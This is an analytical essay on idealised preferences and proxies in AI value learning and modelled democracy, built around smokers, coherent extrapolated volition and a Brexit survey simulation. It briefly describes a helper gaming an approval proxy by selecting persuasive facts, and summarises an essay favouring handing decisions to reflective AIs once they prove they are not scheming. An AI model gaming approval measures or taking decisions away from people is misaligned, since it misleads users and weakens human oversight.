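# Idealised Preferences and the Proxy Problem in Value Learning

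## Ordinary, informed and idealised preferences

An idealised preference is what a person would want under specified better conditions, such as more information, better reasoning or longer reflection. Political theorists use the idea to ask what an electorate would choose if it knew more about politics. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to ask what a system should aim at when the person it serves is mistaken. Neither group can observe idealised preferences directly, so both have to estimate them from what people do and say under their actual conditions.

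A man smokes a packet a day because he wrongly believes that smoking hardly affects his health. He would stop if he knew the truth. He asks a helper, human or machine, to fetch cigarettes. Should the helper serve the choice he makes, or the one he would make with true beliefs? The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) raises this case in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, at the end of an argument about how machines could learn what people value, and leaves the question open.

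The man's ordinary preference is what he chooses, reports or approves now, with his present knowledge and habits. It is for cigarettes. His informed preference is an idealised preference in which only his factual knowledge improves. A formula from de Font-Reaulx makes the change exact: the value of an outcome to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference the person expects it to make to other outcomes they care about. Put invented numbers on it. The pleasure of smoking is worth 10 to the man and a grave illness is worth −200. He thinks smoking adds nothing to his chance of illness, so smoking comes out at 10 and he smokes. Suppose the true increase is ten percentage points. The sum becomes 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −10, and he stops. He enjoys smoking as much as before and dreads illness as much as before; one probability has moved. (The sum assumes that learning the truth leaves the 10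 and the −200 alone. Real learning may not.)

More information does not always resolve a conflict in someone's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. If this smoker already knows the risks, his informed preference is as divided as his ordinary one, and he will still buy cigarettes while saying he wants to quit. A reflective preference is an idealised preference that the person would still endorse after considering the reasons for and against it. His is presumably to quit, but it does not govern what he does.

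A woman might know the risks of smoking precisely, have thought them over, and smoke anyway because she likes it. Her ordinary, informed and reflective preferences all favour smoking, so idealised preferences need not be wholesome. Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind researcher with a background in political theory, makes this point in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), drawing on David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and rational and still desire almost anything.

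A definition of reflective preference must also specify when the person reflects. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a related quantity, reflective endorsement, by whether a person would rather have had a readily available revision of a whole course of events, judged by the preferences they hold at some closing time T. The answer depends on T, since the regretful smoker may endorse his evening at midnight but reject it when he is sixty. He may also reach T without having considered any reasons, so endorsement at T can fall short of reflective preference as defined here.

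### Six possible targets

Gabriel separated six things that an AI system could align with, which people tend to group under the word "values". In the case of the misinformed smoker and his request, they differ as follows.

| Target | What the helper does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Fetches exactly what he names, from a shop two hundred miles away if he forgot to say "nearby" |
| Intentions | Fetches his usual brand from the corner shop |
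| Revealed preferences | Notices that he buys a packet every morning and orders one unasked |
| Ideal preferences | Works out that he would not smoke if he had true beliefs, and tells him why or holds back |
| Interests | Protects his health, whether or not he would ever care about it |
| Values | Also weighs his right to decide, and the lungs of the people he lives with |

Gabriel's ideal preferences are those of a person who is both rational and informed, a wider notion than informed preference in the sense above. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is wider still. Under his proposal, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

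Most practice falls in the third row. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that existing systems rely heavily on human preferences, for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, and reports an emerging consensus that this is not enough. Preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, as when people who have had little learn to want little. Moving down one row deals with misinformation and may help with adaptation, if the person comes to see what else was possible. It does not address harmful preferences, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt a neighbour.

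Gabriel moves from ideal preferences to interests, and then to values. To define ideal preferences, he argues, one must first say what rationality requires, and philosophers disagree about that more than they disagree about what makes a life go well. Interests, in turn, leave out matters such as fairness between people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects what it calls the preferentist approach, in which human preferences are the basic material and an aligned system is one that maximises their satisfaction. If that criticism is right, even a perfect estimate of everybody's reflective preferences would leave much of the alignment problem unsolved. The estimate would still be useful, because a helper that cannot tell what the smoker would want if he knew the truth cannot easily weigh that preference against anything else.

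### Two fields that need an estimate

Epistocracy is a political system that formally distributes power according to knowledge or competence. The idea goes back to Plato. John Stuart Mill wanted extra votes for the educated, and Jason Brennan has defended restricting the vote to citizens who can demonstrate competence. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) raises David Estlund's demographic objection to these proposals, which is that the educated may share biases that come with being wealthy, white or privileged, so a reasonable person can doubt that they would rule better. *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (Ingham and Wiens) adds that a designer can test for knowledge and good faith only imperfectly. A more serious problem is that there is no direct measure of who votes "correctly", because in most contests people reasonably disagree about which option is best. The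 epistocrat therefore has to estimate how a more competent electorate would choose, and cannot check that estimate against known correct votes.

Under Ahlstrom-Vij's own scheme, everyone keeps the vote, and a statistical model built on survey data then estimates what the same public would have preferred had it been informed. Political scientists' estimates of this kind are called enlightened preferences here. Brennan classes such a scheme as epistocracy, which Ahlstrom-Vij calls a mistake. He has a point under the definition above, since no citizen gains or loses formal power through their own test score. The simulated citizens know more than the real ones, though he does not claim that they are ideal in any strong sense. Because they never existed, their votes can only be estimated.

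Value learning methods let an AI system infer what people value from their behaviour, judgements or words. They usually produce a utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically by how much a person values them. Inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known family of these methods, works backwards from a person's choices to a utility function that would explain them, but many different functions could explain the same choices. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If the system already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it can guess that he made a mistake, but that guess depends on its earlier knowledge rather than on his behaviour.

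A purchase of cigarettes is ambiguous in the same way, since the buyer may accept the risk of smoking or not believe in it. Observing more behaviour may not resolve the ambiguity. Evans and colleagues point out that a model can predict a regretful smoker's behaviour well and still fail to identify what he values. Engineers can check the model's predictions against his behaviour, but they have no comparable way to check the values it infers. People also care about many outcomes that they never get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx, for example, would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but no record of his behaviour so far shows this.

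### Proxies and how to test them

When one man holds one false belief, we can learn his informed preference by telling him the truth and watching what he does. Nobody can do that for a whole electorate on every question, and an AI system that makes thousands of small decisions for its user cannot stop to educate him before each one. Both fields therefore use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for an idealised preference that nobody can observe. For the misinformed smoker, the proxy might be his shopping record, a button he presses when he is pleased, his doctor's opinion, or the choices of people much like him who know what smoking does.

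To decide whether any such stand-in is good enough, ask three things of it:

1. Does the proxy differ from ordinary preference where people are mistaken?
2. Can anyone check the difference?
3. Does the proxy survive once someone optimises decisions for it?

The shopping record fails the test of difference, and so does the button, because he will press it when the cigarettes arrive. The choices of similar people who know the risk might pass. But the test asks for difference only "where people are mistaken". The man is not wrong about which brand he likes, and a proxy that overruled him on that would be worse. Difference is also easy to produce, since even a coin toss departs from what he wants about half the time.

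Claims about idealised preferences therefore need a check. Suppose the helper withholds the cigarettes, and a year later the man is grateful. The helper can claim that this was what the man really wanted, but could have found a similar story if the man had been furious. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes this complaint about intentions, which nobody observes directly and which can mean an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. With so many possible meanings, anyone can reconstruct an intention to suit the result, so the target has to be settled beforehand. The complaint applies with more force to idealised preferences, which are even further from anything observable. To make a checkable claim, the helper would have to predict that the man will stop buying cigarettes if given specific facts and a month to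 think, and somebody would then have to give him those facts. *Constructive Alignment* faces the same demand, and says that using its measure requires specifying how to elicit or infer the person's endorsement and which parts of the past count as open to revision.

Optimisation is a separate hazard, because a proxy may track its object well enough when nobody acts on it but stop doing so once it becomes the goal. If the helper is scored on whether the smoker says he now understands the risks and is content with his choice, the honest way to score well is to explain the risks, but it is quicker to pick the facts and phrasing that get a yes. Something similar has happened with clicks, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* connects the pursuit of user engagement with the spread of misinformation online.

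Ahlstrom-Vij expects political parties under his scheme to appeal to the public's modelled preferences instead of its actual ones, and to try to predict what the model will produce. He thinks this would benefit movements based on knowledge. It might, but a party that can predict the model can also learn to influence its results, and what changes those results might not persuade an informed public.

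### Two ways to fail

Drift occurs when fitting, testing or optimisation removes the difference between a proxy for reflective preference and ordinary preference. It can happen without bad faith. Suppose engineers want to model what smokers would want on reflection. They have no data on reflection, so they fit the model to purchases. They show its recommendations to smokers and discard the versions smokers dislike. Then they train the helper to maximise approval. Each step is defensible engineering, but the helper ends up fetching cigarettes, as it would if it had been built to follow the smokers' ordinary preferences.

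In the opposite failure, the proxy differs greatly from the person's ordinary preferences because it takes on the preferences of whoever sets the standard. For example, a helper that follows a health official's view of what smokers ought to want will hide cigarettes from a woman who knows the risks and has decided to smoke. Gabriel sees the same danger for whole societies. He thinks common-sense morality is deeply flawed, but in the Future of Life Institute interview he doubts that anyone should force people to live by more enlightened beliefs that they do not endorse or cannot understand.

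Setting a standard for being informed is hard to avoid, since even in an epistocracy somebody has to write the knowledge test. Ahlstrom-Vij (2024), in *Political Knowledge*, rejects the charge that the usual tests encode elitist assumptions. His earlier paper addresses the narrower worry that such tests reward technical knowledge of politics and ignore knowing what it is like to go hungry or face racism. He replies that the statistical model holds income, race and similar traits constant, and so preserves whatever people have learned from living with them. The reply is fair but partial, because only technical knowledge still counts towards being informed.

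AI developers also set standards, sometimes without saying so. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that developers train a single reward model, the component that scores a system's outputs, on the preferences of a limited pool of annotators and then deploy it to billions of people, which builds particular cultural norms and communication styles into the system's behaviour. Other developers publish their standards. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, is a long description of the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and is used in training them. Publication lets outsiders see whose standard it is, but does not show that users would endorse it on reflection.

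A standard-setter's proxy can easily differ from ordinary preference. The health official's view differs from the misinformed man's choice in the right direction, so on his case alone it looks like an excellent guide to what he would want. But it is wrong about the woman, and anyone who checks it only on people who turn out to have been mistaken will never discover that error.

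## What idealisation requires and whether it has a definite answer

To estimate what a person would want under better conditions, we first have to decide what to change about the person. Most proposals draw on four operations: adding facts, correcting reasoning, removing impulses the person disowns, and letting the person develop further. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an example of each, mostly about a man called Fred.

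Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it is there. If he learned that the diamond was in box B, he would ask for B. In a second example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, with no new information, they would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

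In the third example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. This is a rationalisation, and his real motive is hatred. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. In the last example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and somebody asks him what an AI's code should look like. He would need years of education before he could answer, and would have to work through moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible Freds would probably arrive at different designs after that education.

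When Fred learns about the boxes, one of his beliefs changes, but he still wants the diamond. The case of Steve is less clear-cut because someone has to decide that Fred's belief about hatred outranks the hatred, although both are his. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, acknowledges that extra self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should control the others. It is hard to say how much of the hunter-gatherer's present outlook would remain after he finished studying.

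### Full-information theories

Philosophers used the first two operations long before anyone applied them to machines. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for itself, moral considerations aside, that option is better for them. Full-information theories generalise this by identifying what is good for someone with what that person would want if they knew all about the world and about what each option would be like. Part of their appeal, according to Loeb (1995) in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, is that they tie a person's good to that person's own motives, whereas a theory without this connection needs an explanation of why anyone should take an interest in their own good.

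The theories differ in what they do with the information. The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted people to confront their desires with the relevant facts, repeatedly and vividly, and to keep the desires that survived. A fear of dogs that faded under this treatment would not count, even if the person had never disowned it. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those they would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He then had the moral theorist exclude sadism, envy and malice from the moral sum, whatever the person thought of this.

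On Peter Railton's view, as Shemmer (2011) states it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Railton added the step of "wanting me to want it" because the two selves' desires can differ. For example, my fully informed self knows who committed the murder in every detective novel and has no wish to read one, but might well want me to. Shemmer argues, however, that the informed self cannot reasonably want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want as I am, so its recommendations are limited to what it could reliably convey to me.

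### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition uses all four operations and applies them to everyone at once. Yudkowsky stated the proposal in a single sentence, which he called poetic, and then explained it clause by clause.

| Clause | In plain words |
|---|---|
| "Knew more" | Give people the true facts, as when Fred learns which box to ask for |
| "Thought faster" | Give them more time and more capacity to reason |
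| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Let their wishes about their own character take effect, so that Fred's hatred of Steve loses its hold |
| "Had grown up farther together" | Let them develop in one another's company, since people do not form their values alone |
| "Converges rather than diverges" | Act where the likely paths of development lead to the same wish, and elsewhere leave the choice open |
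| "Cohere rather than interfere" | Act where different people's wishes agree, taking account of how strong and how settled they are |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Ask people which of their own desires should count, and use those |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Let the procedure rewrite or replace itself if people would want that |

Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a mild, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is high when nobody can predict what the extrapolated person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain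 the result to the person as they are now, and ranges from results they would readily agree with to results they would find incomprehensible.

Spread, muddle and distance all weaken the case for acting, and they weaken an instruction to do something much faster than an instruction not to. If our remote future selves turn out to prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that is a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake but a fair reason not to destroy any that already exists. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

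Yudkowsky set a stricter rule for people dealing with their friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because humans are bad at extrapolating one another's preferences and too inclined to interfere for somebody's own good.

### Did the voter really want it?

Ahlstrom-Vij cannot accept such a strict rule, because modelled democracy would replace the votes people report with an estimate of how they would vote if informed, and some of those people will have heard the arguments. He defends modelled democracy by claiming that people's informed preferences are their real ones. Suppose a voter who cares about the economy must choose between two economic policies that are identical except that one greatly reduces immigration. She wrongly believes that immigration damages the economy, so she picks the policy that reduces it. If she discovered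 her mistake, she would pick the other policy, and she could reasonably say that the first was not what she really wanted. On Ahlstrom-Vij's account, she never preferred the policy she originally chose.

A rival reading is that she did prefer the restrictive policy and her preference then changed. He opposes this reading with what he calls the argument from regret. If her preference simply changed, she should feel about her own vote as she feels about a stranger's vote for the same bad policy. But her own vote troubles her more, which he takes as a sign that she let herself down by acting against what she preferred.

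The argument proves too much, because people feel worse about their own past acts than about similar acts by others even when their own acts expressed their preferences exactly. A man who bullied a classmate for fun, knowing what he was doing, may be far more ashamed of it thirty years later than he is of bullies he reads about. His shame doesn't show that he really preferred kindness at the time. He is responsible for what he did and not for what strangers did, which is enough to explain the difference.

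The immigration example is persuasive simply because the voter wanted prosperity before and after she learned the economics, and had been wrong about how to get it. If she had wanted less immigration for its own sake, the economics would not have changed her mind. We would naturally say her preference had changed if she had met some immigrants and begun to care what happened to them. So the claim about real preferences holds when the person's aim stays the same, but a model that compares informed with uninformed voters does not show whether it did.

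Ahlstrom-Vij does not claim that satisfying informed preferences is what makes a life go well, and he would not model whom someone should marry or what career they should follow, because those choices mainly affect the chooser. Votes affect everybody, which he thinks makes the charge of paternalism much weaker. That is a fair answer to the complaint about interference, but a voter could accept it and still deny that the estimated preference is hers.

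### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists often treat a choice as a true preference plus an error, and hope to recover the preference by subtracting the error. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification and criticise it. They argue that it assumes a rational agent inside the person, whose consistent preferences would show in the person's choices if psychological quirks didn't interfere, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

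Suppose a man in a canteen takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. The position of the dishes seems irrelevant, so someone trying to purify his preferences will call one of the two choices a mistake. But he knows what cake and fruit are and has made no error in logic, so it is unclear which choice that is. Perhaps he just wants whatever the counter prompts him to want. An economist who declares fruit to be his true preference has most likely brought in a view about health. The man may have no true preference between cake and fruit. This is a worse problem than the one with inferring values from behaviour, where a theorem shows that many different sets of values fit the same actions, but one of them might still be the true one.

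Defenders of idealisation can reply that they seldom need a complete inner agent. A helper can correct Fred about the boxes knowing only that he wants the diamond. A helper can also act without a consistent ranking. Arbital considers somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, a circle that no utility function can represent. A helper could let him choose from all three at once, work out which he would enjoy most, or explain the circle to him and see what he asks for. Failing that, the helper could leave the topping to him and make sure the pizza is not poisoned. All of these are reasonable, but the first three may well produce different pizzas, so a helper who settles on one of them has adopted a rule for helping rather than discovered a ranking he already had.

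### Why idealise at all?

Some idealising is hard to avoid. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics (2006)* argues that if a person's disapproval were enough to make something morally wrong for that person, they could never be mistaken and would have no use for reflection. Similarly, if whatever Fred asks for counts as what he wants, nobody can correct him about the boxes.

David Enoch agrees that actual desires give bad answers. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), he asks what entitles people who think that desires make things good to appeal to improved desires. He compares this to checking a watch's batteries, which we do because the time does not depend on what the watch reads, and a well-kept watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, a dying battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for them, there seems to be nothing for improved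 desires to track more accurately. And if there is an independent good for desires to track, then the desires are no longer what makes it good.

Sobel replies with an example about ice cream. Someone who wants to find out which flavour a person likes best will have them cleanse their palate between samples, vary the order and make sure that no taste of toothpaste lingers. These steps give the person a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour would be like, without assuming that any flavour is correct independently of what they like. For Sobel, the desires with authority are the ones formed in the light of such an idea. He adds that Enoch exempts theories that openly revise our ordinary notion of value, and that many full-information theorists offered theirs in that spirit. Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

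Sobel has the better argument about facts and experience, but his answer is harder to apply to Fred's hatred. Toothpaste has nothing to do with ice cream, whereas Fred hates Steve himself and may understand him quite accurately. The watch example also raises a practical difficulty for anyone building a proxy. Because the time doesn't depend on the watch, anyone can show that a watch is slow by comparing it with a good clock. But if the idealising procedure itself makes the answer right, nothing outside the procedure can show that it is faulty, and we can test only whether the proxy matches what the procedure would produce.

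### Could anybody be fully informed?

A person can sample a dozen flavours of ice cream in an afternoon, but sampling different lives would take longer. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach, the most popular form of idealisation, unworkable. Fifteen years later, he defended idealisation against Enoch.

Part of what matters about a life can perhaps be learnt only by living it, so the idealised person has to try each candidate life. They might live them one after another and remember each, but somebody who remembers a career in a capital city cannot find out what village life is like for a person who has known nothing else. Or they might lose their memory between lives and get it all back at the end. They then have to weigh verdicts reached from inside different lives against one another, and the facts do not determine the weights.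 Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations idealisation removes do much to shape our capacity to value things as we do.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts the authority of the idealised person, whom Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, calls the Ideal Advisor. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that the theory identifies her with her present motives, though she may have ideals at odds with them. If a timid woman wishes she were brave, advice based on her present motives and all the facts may still be timid. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals are themselves among her motives, so the idealisation includes her wish to be brave. This reply works up to a point, but we must still explain why the wish should override the timidity, which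 is the same problem we faced with Fred and Steve.

Sobel's critics mostly propose weaker requirements for idealisation. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of his argument by the writer Gwern, suggests dropping the assumption that the idealised judge never errs. A judge who may sometimes be wrong also does not need complete information. Gwern cites Stephen Campbell, who would compare lives in pairs, use points to break ties, and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. A commentator on the outline adds that a good theory may leave some pairs of lives unranked, much as a sensible definition of baldness leaves some cases undecided.

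These are good replies for anyone who has to produce an estimate, since no survey or machine would rank lives perfectly anyway. But they change the target from what a fully informed person would want to what a better-informed person would want. Someone then has to decide how much better informed that person should be, and through which experiences. Loeb saw a problem with deciding how much information to include. If only the science of a person's own day counts as relevant, then what is good for them depends on when they live.

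### When the order decides

The order in which an ideal reasoner learns facts does not affect her conclusion. If she starts at even odds that a firm will survive, and one report triples the odds while another halves them, she ends at three to two whichever she reads first. Real people are often swayed by what they heard first or last, but that is a fault in reasoning, and correcting such faults is one of the four operations.

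Experiences that alter what a person values need not behave like this. Suppose that Nadia has to choose between living alone in a cabin and sharing a crowded house. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to solitude, and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to company. She starts at 0.5 and sensibly decides to try each for a winter. But living a certain way gives her a taste for it, so a winter in the cabin moves *w* 60 per cent of the way from its current value to 1, and a winter in the house moves it 60 per cent of the way to 0.

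- **Cabin first:** *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the winter in the house then brings it down to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. She chooses the house.
- **House first:** *w* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the winter in the cabin then lifts it to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. She chooses the cabin.

In both cases she has had the same two experiences, knows the same facts and has reasoned without error. The numbers are invented, but people do come home from long trips with changed tastes. More experience would not remove the effect of order if each winter kept affecting her as strongly. If she alternated for years, *w* would settle into a loop, at about 0.71 after every winter alone and 0.29 after every winter in company. If each winter moved her less than the one before, so that she was in effect averaging them, the order would gradually stop mattering, but *w* would also approach 0.5, where she has no preference.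 Which pattern fits the real Nadia depends on her psychology, and an instruction to give her more experience does not determine which one it is.

Nadia may not be able to choose the order herself. Her present self may have no view, or one that she would drop after a week in the cabin. Asking her idealised self is circular, because we would need an order before we had an idealised self to ask. We could ask both of the later Nadias, but each may well approve of the route that gave her the values she now has. Such approval is weak evidence for a procedure, since effective brainwashing would also win the approval of the people it produced. Arbital concedes part of this when it describes even "know more" as a complicated, value-laden term.

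A proxy for Nadia's reflective preference could still be accurate about several things. It could predict that she would choose the house after trying the cabin and then the house, which somebody could check. It could also give the probability of each choice, which would be equal if the two orders were equally likely. And it could identify options that rank the same on both routes. For example, a bedsit beside a motorway, with neither quiet nor company and a value of 0.1, comes last either way, so a helper can rule it out without knowing which winter came first. But the statement that Nadia wants the cabin on reflection is neither accurate nor inaccurate until somebody specifies the route. Whoever chooses the route can therefore strongly influence the answer. A letting agent with a cabin to fill could send her to the crowded house first, then truthfully advertise that customers who had tried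 both preferred the cabin.

Supporters of coherent extrapolated volition can reply that their proposal already allows for disagreement between routes of idealisation, because the AI would act only where the routes agree. On Arbital's account, people would agree after any amount of reflection that they do not want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but would go on disagreeing about pizza. The AI would prevent the first and leave the second alone. This is probably the best reply available, and it may be enough for catastrophes, but nobody knows how much else the routes agree on. They seem likely to disagree about immigration, taxes and how to bring up children, which are the questions on which political theorists most want an estimate of idealised preferences. People can decide to defer to one procedure because they trust it, but they would then be choosing their values rather than finding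 out what those values had been.

### Machines that change their minds

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) would put much more weight on reflection than this. Its author, a pseudonymous blogger, was then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The paper defends handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change in response to moral argument. It argues that such systems could be wiser, kinder and faster than people. It also argues that nearly all past societies did terrible things without thinking them wrong, and that an AI with fixed present-day values would preserve our own errors. Before the handover, the systems must show that they are not scheming and that they are good at philosophy. They must also have stable preferences but be willing to revise them for good reasons, and they must have done well with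 smaller decisions, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog wants the machines to pursue the moral facts, if there are any. If there are none, he wants them to act like a parliament whose seats match the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, 50 per cent of the seats go to those who want the greatest total welfare, 30 per cent to those who judge outcomes by how they affect particular individuals, and 20 per cent to those who think an extra life adds value only above a certain level of welfare. But these shares are themselves an idealised preference. If humanity met the same arguments in a different order and the shares became 35, 45 and 20 per cent, the second group would be the largest, and the concept of "ideal reflection" does not determine which set of shares to use.

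The essay responds to readers who fear that machines will end up with alien values. It argues that if you would refuse a drink on learning that it was poisoned, you have reason to refuse it now, and that the same goes for whatever else you would want on reflection. As with Fred's box, though, only a belief changes in this example. The wish to stay alive does not change, so the example lends little support to deferring to reflection that would replace the wish itself.

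Bentham's Bulldog's stronger reply is that values will change greatly over long periods whatever we do. Without deliberate effort, the values that last will be those that spread best, and change led by argument is surely better. People could also keep the solar system for their own purposes and leave the distant resources to the machines. Both points count against freezing present values, but they do not show that reflective machines would agree with one another, or with us after similar reflection. The essay proposes, as one test, asking professional philosophers whether an AI has become better at philosophy than the best humans. Two systems could both pass that test and still disagree about what to do because they had considered the same arguments in a different order.

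## Estimating an informed public from surveys

Political scientists survey the public, compare people who know a lot about politics with otherwise similar people who know little, and use the difference to estimate how the public would answer if everyone knew a lot. The result is called an enlightened preference. The method puts nobody through any new experience, so researchers don't have to choose which experience a person should have. It estimates only an informed preference, because it doesn't correct anyone's reasoning or test whether they would stand by their answer after thinking it over.

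There are simpler ways to look for an informed public. A pollster can ask screening questions hard enough that many people say "don't know", and then exclude them. But Ahlstrom-Vij, following the political scientist Scott Althaus, points out that the people excluded come mostly from particular social groups, so those who remain may be informed but are unlikely to be representative. Organisers of deliberative polls recruit a representative sample and brief it, though Althaus doubts that a couple of days can replace the habits and background knowledge of people who have followed politics for years. Simulation is an attempt to get a public that is both informed and representative.

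### The calculation

The survey records each person's political preferences, such as their vote or their view on taxes, and characteristics such as age, income, education and region. It also tests their political knowledge. In American surveys, the questions include who is Speaker of the House, which party controls each chamber of Congress, and what has happened to the budget deficit.

Suppose the preference is a vote for Remain or Leave. The analyst fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

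ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + b·kᵢ + c·dᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i reports voting Remain, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of that vote. The person's knowledge score is kᵢ, and dᵢ lists their recorded characteristics. The number a sets a starting level, and c is a list of weights, one for each characteristic. The number b is the change in the log odds associated with one extra point of knowledge among people with the same characteristics. A computer picks the values of a, b and c that best fit the reported votes.

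The analyst then replaces everyone's score with K, the highest score, and changes nothing else:

ln(qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)) = a + b·K + c·dᵢ

The new probability, qᵢ, is the estimated chance that person i would have voted Remain if fully informed. The average of the qᵢ is the public's enlightened preference. The information effect is this average minus the share of people who reported voting Remain.

The second step changes people's estimated probabilities most when they are poorly informed and evenly balanced between the options, and doesn't change them for anyone who already has the top score. For example, if a woman has an estimated 40 per cent probability of voting Remain, and raising her score to the maximum adds 0.5 to her log odds, her probability becomes 52 per cent. If her neighbour has the same score but starts at 95 per cent, the same addition raises his probability only to 97 per cent.

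With a single value of b, more knowledge moves everyone in the same direction, which is a strong assumption. The economist Bryan Caplan, describing the method on Econlib in 2008, noted that analysts can let the effect differ between groups, since knowledge might make rich people keener on markets and poor people keener on government. Analysts do this by adding terms that multiply the knowledge score by income or another characteristic, which leaves more quantities to estimate from the same survey.

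### The 2016 referendum

Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to Britain's referendum on membership of the European Union. He used the British Election Study's face-to-face interviews with 2,194 people in 2017. Of these, 902 said they had voted Remain, 893 said Leave, and the others had not voted or did not know. After he removed everyone with missing answers, 1,467 people were left, of whom 49.4 per cent had reported voting Remain, compared with 48.1 per cent in the referendum itself.

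He dropped two of the survey's six knowledge questions because they were so easy that they barely separated informed people from uninformed ones. He scored the other four with an item response model, which treats knowledge as a hidden quantity and gives more weight to the questions that best distinguish people who know a lot from people who know little. The regression controlled for age, gender, ethnic group, religion, education, work, income, marital status, living situation, region, union membership and whether the person identified with a party. People who knew more were still more likely to have voted Remain, and a relationship that strong would rarely appear by chance (p = 0.0007).

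When he raised every score to the maximum, support for Remain rose from 49.4 to 54.5 per cent, an information effect of 5.1 percentage points, or about 75 of the 1,467 people changing sides. This assumes that every informed person votes. In another version he added abstention as a third option. Support for Remain was then 55 per cent, and turnout rose from 87 to 93 per cent.

"Fully informed" here means only that a person answered all four questions correctly, which gave the maximum score of 0.83. Scales of this type usually put the average person near 0 and count one standard deviation as 1. If this one does, the simulated voter is clearly above average but not an expert.

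He argues that four quiz questions can indicate how well someone understands a referendum, because people who can name foreign leaders usually know a great deal else about politics. He cites work by Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who found that scales of as few as five questions correlate with interviewers' impressions of how informed people are and with how much people take part in politics. They also found that someone who knows one area of politics well usually knows the others, so the exact mix of questions matters little.

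Althaus also argues, less convincingly, from his models' larger estimated effects on high-school dropouts, poor people and people in rural areas, who we would expect to be less informed. But if these groups score lower on the test, the calculation raises their scores by more, so we should expect larger changes from the arithmetic. The pattern confirms that the test ranks groups in the expected order, but it doesn't show that learning would produce these changes.

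### Who counts as the same person

The simulation is supposed to inform people without changing anything else about them. The characteristics included in the regression determine what is held fixed, and Ahlstrom-Vij tried three versions of the regression.

| Characteristics the model holds constant | Informed support for Remain | Information effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic characteristics only | 55.7% | 6.3 points |
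| The same, plus party identity and union membership (the main model) | 54.5% | 5.1 points |
| The same again, plus a score for authoritarianism | 51.9% | 2.5 points |

The authoritarianism score came from three questions about whether young people respect traditional British values, whether some crimes deserve the death penalty, and whether lawbreakers should get stiffer sentences. Adding this score halved the effect.

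Ahlstrom-Vij argues that the model should hold some things about a person constant, but not everything. If it held nothing constant, it would apply the average effect of information to everybody and would not show what any particular person would want. If it held all of a person's attitudes constant, knowledge could not change any of them. He therefore holds constant party, religion and union membership, which he regards as central to a person's political self, and leaves authoritarianism out of the main model.

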